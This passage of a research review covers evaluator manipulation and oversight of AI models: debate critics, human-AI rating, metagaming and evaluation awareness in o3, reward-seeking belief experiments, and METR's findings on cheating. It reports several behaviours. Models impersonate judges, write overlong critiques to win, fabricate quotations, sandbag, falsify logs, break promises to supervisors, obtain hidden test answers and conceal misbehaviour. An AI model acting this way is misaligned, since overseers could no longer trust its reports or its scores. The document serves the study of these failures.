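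Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that would explain such differences. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides for itself whether to agree with the solution. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. The researchers compared this setup with one in which the same judge hears only the solver defend its work.

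The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. On a score that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally, the judges gained 14 to 16 points with the main prompt and 7 points with a simpler prompt for one of the pairings. The judges' false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and adding it did not change the score. However, the judge checked solutions much less often, by tens of percentage points, and summarized the critic's objection as an opinion instead of testing it. Assistance can therefore replace the evaluator's own checking without improving on it. Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

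The condition makes the gap argument more specific by requiring the assistant to be better than the judge at finding faults and to stay better as the system improves. Earlier work by William Saunders and co-authors, which Elasky and colleagues cite, found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize but are also better critics. These two effects may not balance.

### A critic during training

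A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do badly once training starts to exploit its mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of roughly the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them to see when the judge was wrong.

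Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of the model's answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, though nobody had asked for it. This is clear evaluator manipulation, and it emerged even though the judge had started out about as good at the problems as the model.

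In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded with whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without debate, and held up with further training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed a little under half the gap. The gain at the peak is small, but the lasting accuracy matters more, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training before accuracy collapses.

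The experiment also showed that assistance can introduce a new source of manipulation. In early runs without a length limit, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words. They think current models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions did not change what it learned, because training rewarded only objections. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solver's answer.

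In preliminary runs, critics that the researchers did not train alongside the solver did no better than no critic at all. This fits the gap argument, since the system being evaluated soon learns to get past a fixed assistant. But training the critic gives it the same incentive to mislead the judge that the solver has. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and co-authors found that accuracy rose but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

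Mathematics is also a favorable case for debate because its problems have definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble recognizing persuasive but wrong arguments when a question has no definite answer.

### People who check an answer they have already seen

In real oversight, people usually know the system's conclusion before they start checking. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects their checking. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favor information that fits one's existing beliefs.

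Researchers recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Next they saw GPT-4's answer, with a note that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then updated their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received about six questions from GPT-4 suggesting what to look into when checking its answer.

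The suggestions did not help. Participants with suggestions answered 73 percent of questions correctly, compared with 74 percent for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The differences between the two groups in how much probability they gave to the correct answer and how far they had moved towards it could also easily be chance. In the first wave, participants with suggestions did significantly worse on all three measures, but this did not recur in the second wave.

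GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time. The participants together spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and did no better than someone who accepted every answer without reading it. They moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but their confidence in its wrong answers still rose after they had researched them. Some said that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation.

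Accuracy is a misleading measure of how well people evaluate AI answers. Someone who approves every answer from a system that is right 95 percent of the time has 95 percent accuracy and a false positive rate of 100 percent. As systems improve, blind approval becomes more accurate, but the evaluator still rewards every remaining error. Recchia and colleagues found signs of blind approval in data from an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and co-authors, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On general knowledge questions, people who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who got it wrong. The researchers suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, which raises accuracy but will not catch a persuasive error.

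The researchers tested only simple kinds of help, with non-experts and two-option questions, and write that their results "say little" about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They did not test debate over several turns, which might have worked better. A better assistant might also have produced a different result. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged only 39 percent of its suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Still, the study shows that asking a model how to check its own answer is not a reliable remedy, especially when the person already leans towards believing it.

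### Dividing the work

Another form of assistance lets an AI rater judge the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, which raters had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. People alone were right 75.1 percent of the time and the AI rater 87.7 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5 percent, while the majority vote of several people reached 71.3 percent. Using people only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

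Accuracy rose further, to 91.3 percent, when the people who rated those sentences could see evidence that the AI had found on the web. They made about 70 fewer errors than the 236 the AI rater made alone. When raters also saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As raters gained experience, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

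*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains in a wider test of nine sets of questions, including long documents, expert science and conversations where someone might be deceiving others. Adding human judgments to those of GPT-5-mini raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9 percent of items, and the model's confidence was a poor indicator of which items those were.

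On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

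Breaking questions into parts and asking people about the uncertain ones helped on several kinds of task, by as much as 25 points on long texts, but it didn't help on the three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suspect this was because the parts were about the content of the conversation rather than whether someone was deceiving. The sample of deception questions is small, but they resemble evaluator manipulation more closely than any others in the study.

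Both trials send people the cases where an AI rater is uncertain. A false report that convinces the rater may therefore never reach a person. Developers could also send people a random sample of the cases where the rater is confident, though most of that effort would go into confirming correct answers.

### What assistance costs

Good assistance takes time. In the COVID-19 trial, each claim took about 11 minutes, so 10,000 judgments would take more than 1,800 hours. Replacing the human judge with a model saves that time, but the system being trained can then again learn to exploit its judge.

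Training with a critic also takes more compute. In the Google DeepMind experiment, half of the training examples went to the critic, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable, so the model needed more steps to reach its best accuracy. Giving the critic its own model would double the memory needed. The 100-word limit may also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

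Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument and found no measurable loss, so a single critique gave almost all the benefit. They tested this only for judging finished answers. Kenton and colleagues found that an additional reply from the solver helped a weak judge during training, but not a stronger one.

Critics also sometimes invent faults. In the bluffing model, wrongly rejecting honest work weakens the incentive to solve tasks, so a developer should count the correct answers that evaluators reject because of a critic, as well as the wrong answers the critic exposes.

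### When the assistant shares the system's faults

The gap argument relies on the assistant being on the evaluator's side. This is uncertain when the assistant is a copy of the system or was trained similarly, because both may make the same mistakes and find the same wrong arguments convincing.

Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 100 false reports, and an AI assistant would catch 60 on its own. If their mistakes are unrelated, the assistant also catches 60 percent of the 70 reports that fool the reviewer, and 28 remain. If the assistant's 60 include all 30 that the reviewer catches, only 30 are new, and 40 remain. Training then favors false reports that exploit weaknesses the two share, and asking the same assistant a second time helps little with these.

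Carro and colleagues' study suggests that discussion among AI judges helps less when the judges share the same faults. The researchers gave some judges true beliefs about a topic and others false ones, then had them read a debate and discuss the answer. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7 percent of the time. Panels of seven copies were no more accurate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven drawn from several companies' models. It lowered accuracy by about 3 points in panels of identical judges, though that drop may be due to chance.

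This favors mixing different models and adding people, whose errors are probably less like a model's. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so mixing them would not remove a shared mistake, such as an error common on the web. Using an older, trusted model as the judge avoids some of the risk that the system and the assistant cooperate, but an older model is also further behind in ability.

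The problem is hardest when debaters cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might do this, but leave the case out of their estimates. Debate's zero-sum reward discourages cooperation within a single round, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. A long optimization horizon could weaken that protection if two copies of a model earned more over many rounds by taking turns losing. No experiment described here has tested for this.

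## Studies of whether models reason about their graders

Debaters who took turns losing would need some understanding of how a judge's verdicts turn into reward. Most of the manipulation described so far does not require this, since selection alone can produce flattery and false reports. Strategic manipulation requires an internal model of the evaluator, because it means choosing what to tell the evaluator based on a prediction about them.

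### Habits and strategies

Suppose one coding assistant habitually ends every report with "the tests pass", even when the tests fail and the programmer always reruns them and catches the false claim. Another makes the false claim only when the conversation suggests that nobody will rerun the tests. If the evaluator changes, the first assistant keeps making the claim until further training removes the habit, while the second can adapt within one conversation.

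However, a model may treat evaluators differently without reasoning strategically about them. The model that Williams and colleagues trained manipulated susceptible users and behaved properly with the rest, but training could have taught it a fixed response to certain hints. A better test is to give a model a fact about its evaluator that never came up in training. If its behavior shifts towards whatever would now earn a higher rating, it is probably predicting how the evaluator will respond.

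Researchers have looked for such predictions in models' written reasoning, in actions such as opening a grading script, and in internal activity. They have also changed what a model believes about its grader and observed the effects. Written reasoning is the easiest to study, but it can omit information the model acts on and include considerations that don't affect its behavior.

### Reasoning outside the task

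Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. They took the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames, for instance, when it reasons that it should follow an instruction because a monitor might notice a violation. This counts even if the model is wrong about the monitor or hasn't decided whether it is in a test. Reasoning about the score doesn't count if the task itself explains how scoring works.

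The research began with a narrower category, alignment-evaluation awareness, in which a model's reasoning mentions that the situation looks like a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published a paper on training models not to scheme. It included measurements from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve capabilities. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training contained no alignment tasks.

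Schoen and Nitishinskaya then had a language model read the reasoning from saved copies (checkpoints) of o3 and flag metagaming. The reasoning came from the same alignment tests and from hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses to measure ability. Metagaming rose on both. Alignment-evaluation awareness stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model had not simply begun to mention alignment tests everywhere.

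The model seems to have become more likely to bring up testing, but not better at recognizing it. When researchers asked it afterwards whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period.

One comparison suggests that the increase in reasoning about evaluation depended on incentives. In one version of a question-answering test, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it an incentive to sandbag (underperform on purpose). In the other version, scoring below the threshold would block deployment, so the model had nothing to gain from failing. Reasoning about the evaluation became significantly more common over training only in the first version. If this reasoning were just a verbal habit, it would probably have become more common in both.

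Longer reasoning does not explain the trend either. In a test about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Metagaming was hard to count because the model began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight, which the researchers found only by reading many samples themselves.

Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behavior, so a rate of 20 percent does not mean that a fifth of the answers were manipulative. In many of the alignment tests, however, misaligned actions became more common during the run or stayed about as frequent. The researchers found no sign that the model had taken on a villainous character, and successful cheating on the training tasks remained very rare. Strategic manipulation requires reasoning about a grader, but careful students also do this when they prepare for an exam.

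### After safety training, and in ordinary use

OpenAI released o3 after further training, including safety training. The effect of this further training on metagaming differed widely between tests. The table compares the last checkpoint from capabilities training with the released model.

| Test | What it tempts the model to do | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | Claim to have finished a task that has no solution | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
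| Sandbagging QA | Fail questions on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | Falsify records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The falling count in the last row may mean that the model reasons less about its graders, but it is weak evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training can also make a model stop writing such reasoning down. The first row matters most for evaluator manipulation because its situation is nearly that of the web shop's assistant, which cannot fix the bug and has to report something. In that row, safety training barely changed how often the model reasoned about its graders.

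Metagaming was nearly absent from ordinary use. In a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic with Codex, its coding agent, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of conversations. In ChatGPT the figure was about 0.03 percent of replies. Both figures cover a mixture of models. They count only cases that a monitor flagged and a person confirmed, so the true rates could be higher, but the gap between 0.03 percent and 58 percent is far too large for missed cases alone to explain. Unlike most ordinary requests, such as for a recipe, the tests put the model in situations where thinking about the grader might help it.

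### A hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a simpler experiment on the same o3 checkpoints. The prompt contained an instruction and a hint that going against the instruction would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3.

The results suggest that the model responded to the hint's meaning. It did not follow the hint when the researchers relabeled reward as a cost or a loss, and over training it increasingly followed hints labeled "score" or "grade". The late checkpoint worked out a hint written in an obscure, hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned.

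Researchers disagreed about what motive this shows. One commenter argued that only a model focused on its immediate score would take such obvious bait, because a model with longer-term aims would avoid giving itself away. The researcher who ran the experiment replied that nobody can tell, because the model's reasoning included so many layers of guessing about what the testers wanted that it supported almost any interpretation. The researcher added that a model with longer-term aims might also take the bait if it expected no serious consequences.

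This disagreement matters for how the risk changes with planning horizon. In the investment model, a system that wants only the score for its current task has no reason to try to win a reviewer's trust for later, while a system that wants future influence does. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly argues that wanting a high reward on the current task is one of several related motives with different risks.

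### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that optimizes for what its developer intends behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree. They do not count a model as reward-seeking if it earns high rewards without representing its grader or its reward, which Alex Turner argued is possible.

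The method has four steps:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader prefers one option and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority is OpenAI's leadership, the users of coding assistants or, as a control that should matter little, European Union law.
2. For each of the two authorities, a language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. These describe what the grader and the other authority prefer and never show an AI model complying, so there is no behavior to imitate.
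3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each picks a given option.

The result is a simple difference:

grader gap = rate of the option when the grader prefers it − rate of the option when the grader prefers the opposite

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Most of the paper uses neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes, a model that writes single quotes isn't doing it for the users.

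An earlier version of the method failed because it gave the model only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership would learn that European law required a certain style, conclude that the leadership must want to obey the law, and switch styles. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize the statement as a test and do whatever it thinks the real evaluator wants.

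The paper reports most gaps in log-odds because differences in percentage points obscure changes near 0 and 100 percent. If a model already chooses an option 98 percent of the time, that rate can rise by only 2 points, however strongly the model responds.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the fact that the original model already leaned that way.

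A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research that had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. The gap on one style feature rose from 33 points in the unmodified model to 86 in the trained one for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss model had internalized the cheating more. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

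### Early and late checkpoints

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They trained 36 copies of each and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

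In the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. This time the documents concerned honesty. For one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and for the other copy it was the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

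| What the model believes the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was rewarded, and less honest when it believed the opposite. Its 87 percent was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty had most of the effect. In the bluffing model, the rate of bluffing changed only when training rewarded particular answers. A model like the late checkpoint could change its rate as soon as it learned that the checks had become stricter or weaker. It would therefore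 be more honest with good evaluators than with weak ones, without any further training.

### Objections to the belief experiments

Better absorption of the documents by later checkpoints is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gaps between the other authorities should then have grown too, and they mostly did not. Differences in how believable the documents are could bias the comparison between the grader and the leadership at any one checkpoint. But every checkpoint got the same documents, so those differences cannot easily explain why the result changed between checkpoints.

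Other limitations are harder to address. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed. They did not broadly check whether training on the documents changed the models in unrelated ways. All the evidence about growth comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks.

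The style experiments also make the grader's preferences conflict with those of unlikely parties, such as the company's leadership. Ignoring leadership's preference about quotation marks is a minor breach, and the model may reasonably have doubted that executives care. This objection doesn't apply to the promise test, because developers do want honesty.

One reader of the forum post on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* noted that the o3 checkpoints had not yet had safety training, which might well have restored the developer's influence. But the same reader pointed out that the released gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader despite its safety training. Another reader asked whether the method works only because no developer has yet trained models to distrust fake documents. The researchers replied that they do not expect such documents to keep working on models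 that are better at noticing contradictions.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes evidence from inside the models. Anthropic identified internal activity associated with awareness of a grader and suppressed it. This lowered the model's reward in training, so the activity had some effect on behavior. But the changes were mostly superficial, such as habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misbehavior. The activity was also weaker in ordinary use than in training. These findings suggest that awareness of a grader can shape a model's work without amounting to a plan.

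Redwood Research takes a similar middle position in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. It lists ways in which current systems routinely act to score well, including playing down problems in their own work, and calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent". That description seems to fit the o3 results too. The late checkpoint responded strongly to beliefs about its grader, but this disposition appeared on short programming tasks and faded on longer ones, whereas Cotra's Alex weighs every answer by its effect on reward.

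### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) claimed a law by which models recognize tests more reliably as they grow. If this holds, developers could forecast part of the risk from size alone. The study covered 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

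They looked for awareness with a probe of each model's internal activity. For each layer of a model, they averaged the activity on prompts that resembled tests and on prompts that resembled real use, and took the difference as a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far the activity pointed in that direction. The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that this detector ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each model they took the best layer and its distance from 0.5, and they reported that this distance follows a power law:

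distance from 0.5 = a × sizeᵇ

Such a law cannot hold for long as models grow, because the AUROC's distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters has an AUROC of 0.7, and the distance doubles with each tenfold increase in size. A model ten times larger would reach 0.9, and one a hundred times larger would need 1.3, which is above the maximum of 1. Because the measure uses only the distance, a detector that ranks prompts the wrong way round also counts as evidence of awareness. The researchers left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the main analysis after finding that they did not follow the trend, citing signs that the models had seen benchmark questions in training.

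Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested that exclusion. Two checks found no sign that Qwen models had memorized the questions used in both studies. Manek then compared models of different sizes within each family instead of comparing families. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, AUROC rose with size from 0.71 to 0.79, dropped to 0.69 for the model with 7 billion parameters and was 0.73 for the largest. In Google's Gemma 2 family, it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.66 to 0.59.

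Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. Their answers often disagreed with the detector. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the strongest internal signal, at 0.87, but answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. A model can contain information without using it, so a probe's score is weak evidence of whether the model would act differently in a test.

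*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study, tested whether 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, could tell test conversations from real ones. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by only about 0.07. At that rate, a model would have to be 5 to 270 times larger to match the gain from instruction tuning. Letting models reason at length before answering did not reliably improve their scores.

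Much of the models' apparent awareness of being tested was sensitivity to format. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which people rarely send to an assistant. When the researchers varied format and purpose independently, so that test questions could look casual and real requests could look like exam papers, the best model's score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

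On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of harmful requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2 percent, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2 percent. Greater caution under observation accounts for only the first drop. Of 15 correlations between measures of awareness, only one was significant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open models and of successive training stages of OLMo 3, also concludes that no single number captures evaluation awareness.

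Evaluation awareness may still be connected with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that smaller models rely on a prompt's format, while larger ones often reason about its context. Maheep Chaudhary also led the power-law study. If this finding holds up, a slow rise in AUROC could hide a change from a crude method to a better one. But the six models had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

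Leading commercial models may also do much better than these open ones. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier test in which nine such models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Companies rarely publish the size of these models, so it is unclear whether size or training explains the result. Like the probe studies, this earlier work measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked. That ability did not improve while o3's unprompted remarks about tests became ten times as common.

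The o3 results and the open-model studies both show that training after the initial stage matters a great deal, as the persuasion experiments did for persuasive skill. A forecast of strategic manipulation should therefore depend less on the next model's size than on how much reinforcement learning it gets and what its graders reward.

### From automated graders to human raters

Most of this evidence concerns automated graders, such as unit tests, scoring programs and the fictional code grader in the documents. It would take a further argument to conclude that a model that reasons about these graders would also reason about a paid rater or a user.

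Several observations suggest that models' reasoning about automated graders would extend to human evaluators. The late o3 checkpoint responded to reward, score and grade alike, which looks more like a general idea of being judged than knowledge of one program. In the promise test, it misled a supervisor to satisfy the grader. In another test, it had to send a copy of its private survey answers to an "AI Safety Review Board", and it reasoned about whether anyone could compare the two versions. The hint experiment included a warning that a person would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the instructions. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time, and in some of its reasoning it concluded that the warning was a bluff, which is a prediction about people, though a poorly supported one. Models have also read far more about what persuades and fools people than about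 any grading program.

However, a test suite gives the same result every time, so a model is reliably rewarded for predicting it. People disagree with one another, and in RLHF the model's reward usually comes from a separate reward model that smooths out their differences. Training would then teach the model to predict an average rater, which does little to help it recognize that a particular programmer never opens the test log. It would have to learn that from the conversation or from a memory of earlier ones.

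Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context. In their example, a model in ordinary chat might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users, but reason explicitly about graders on agentic tasks that resemble its training. If so, flattery in a chatbot is more likely to be a habit selected by training, while strategic manipulation is more likely in a coding agent that reports to a programmer.

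The belief experiments test whether a model will disregard users to satisfy a grader. They don't cover training that rewards the user's own thumbs-up, where the user is the grader. No experiment described here measures whether a model in that situation prioritizes solving the user's problem or getting the thumbs-up.

The method could be adapted to do so. In the forum discussion, the researchers agreed that it could be used to study sycophancy. One copy of a coding model could learn from documents in which programmers always rerun the tests before rating a report, and another from documents in which they almost never do. Both would then work on tasks they cannot solve. If both falsely reported success 20 percent of the time, the false reports would look like a habit. If the first copy did so 3 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, most of the second copy's false reports would depend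 on what it expected the programmer to check. A second pair of copies would need to learn from documents that differ in the same way but describe programmers who never rate the assistant, since a reminder that people rerun tests could make a model more careful for reasons unrelated to ratings.

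## Evidence on longer planning horizons

A programmer can check most of what matters about a ten-minute fix by rerunning the tests. Tests reveal much less about two days of work, which may include design decisions that no test covers. Researchers have measured fairly well how the length of tasks that models can complete has grown. But evidence on the optimization horizon, which is how long after an action a reward can come and still count towards it, comes mostly from small experiments.

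### How long the tasks have become

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time people needed. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50 percent success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

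*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

These estimates become unreliable once models can do most of the longest tasks. Suppose a model completes 95 percent of one-hour tasks and 45 percent of 16-hour tasks. Fitting a logistic curve to these results against the logarithm of task length gives a 50 percent horizon of about 13 hours. If the model completed 80 percent of the 16-hour tasks instead, the estimate would be about 190 hours, even though it had not been tested on tasks that long. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

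*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

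This pattern is mildly reassuring about persuasion, because fluent models did not persuade these experts to approve poor work. It also means that progress has been fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, which is where persuasion helps least. To get similar progress on research plans or strategy, developers will probably have to train on human or AI judgments of quality, which are easier to influence than a test suite.

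Measurements of real work suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a logistic curve to each month's pair of figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80 percent horizon barely moves, from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but the small change at 80 percent is consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons in real work are far shorter than benchmark trends imply and that the gap is growing. METR itself says that agents do substantially worse when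 people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

Short real-world horizons don't make evaluator manipulation less likely, because an agent that fails a task can either admit it or claim success. In October, OpenAI's agents failed about two thirds of the longer tasks. People also delegate tasks that a model often fails, since an occasional success saves them hours.

### Cheating on long tasks

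In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. It detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimated 50 percent horizon depends enormously on how METR treats those attempts:

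| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would make the model look more capable than it is.

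When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every attempt at those tasks. Cheating is evidently common on long tasks with weak checks. But the result doesn't show that length itself causes cheating. Longer tasks are also harder, so honest attempts fail more often, and METR says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

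The gap was smaller for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that METR estimated its horizon at 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours if cheating counted. The outlet labels the article as AI-generated, so these figures should be treated with caution. If they are right, counting the cheating roughly doubled the estimated horizon of GPT-5.4 and multiplied that of GPT-5.6 Sol by at least 24. Part of that jump arises because small changes in success on the longest tasks move the estimate a great deal.

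The cheating that METR describes exploited software and did not involve persuading anyone. It is therefore little evidence of whether the model would mislead a person who reads its report, though METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehavior. OpenAI's internal incidents with the model included a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behavior. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Cotra predicted the same problem for any developer that penalizes the misbehavior it can find.

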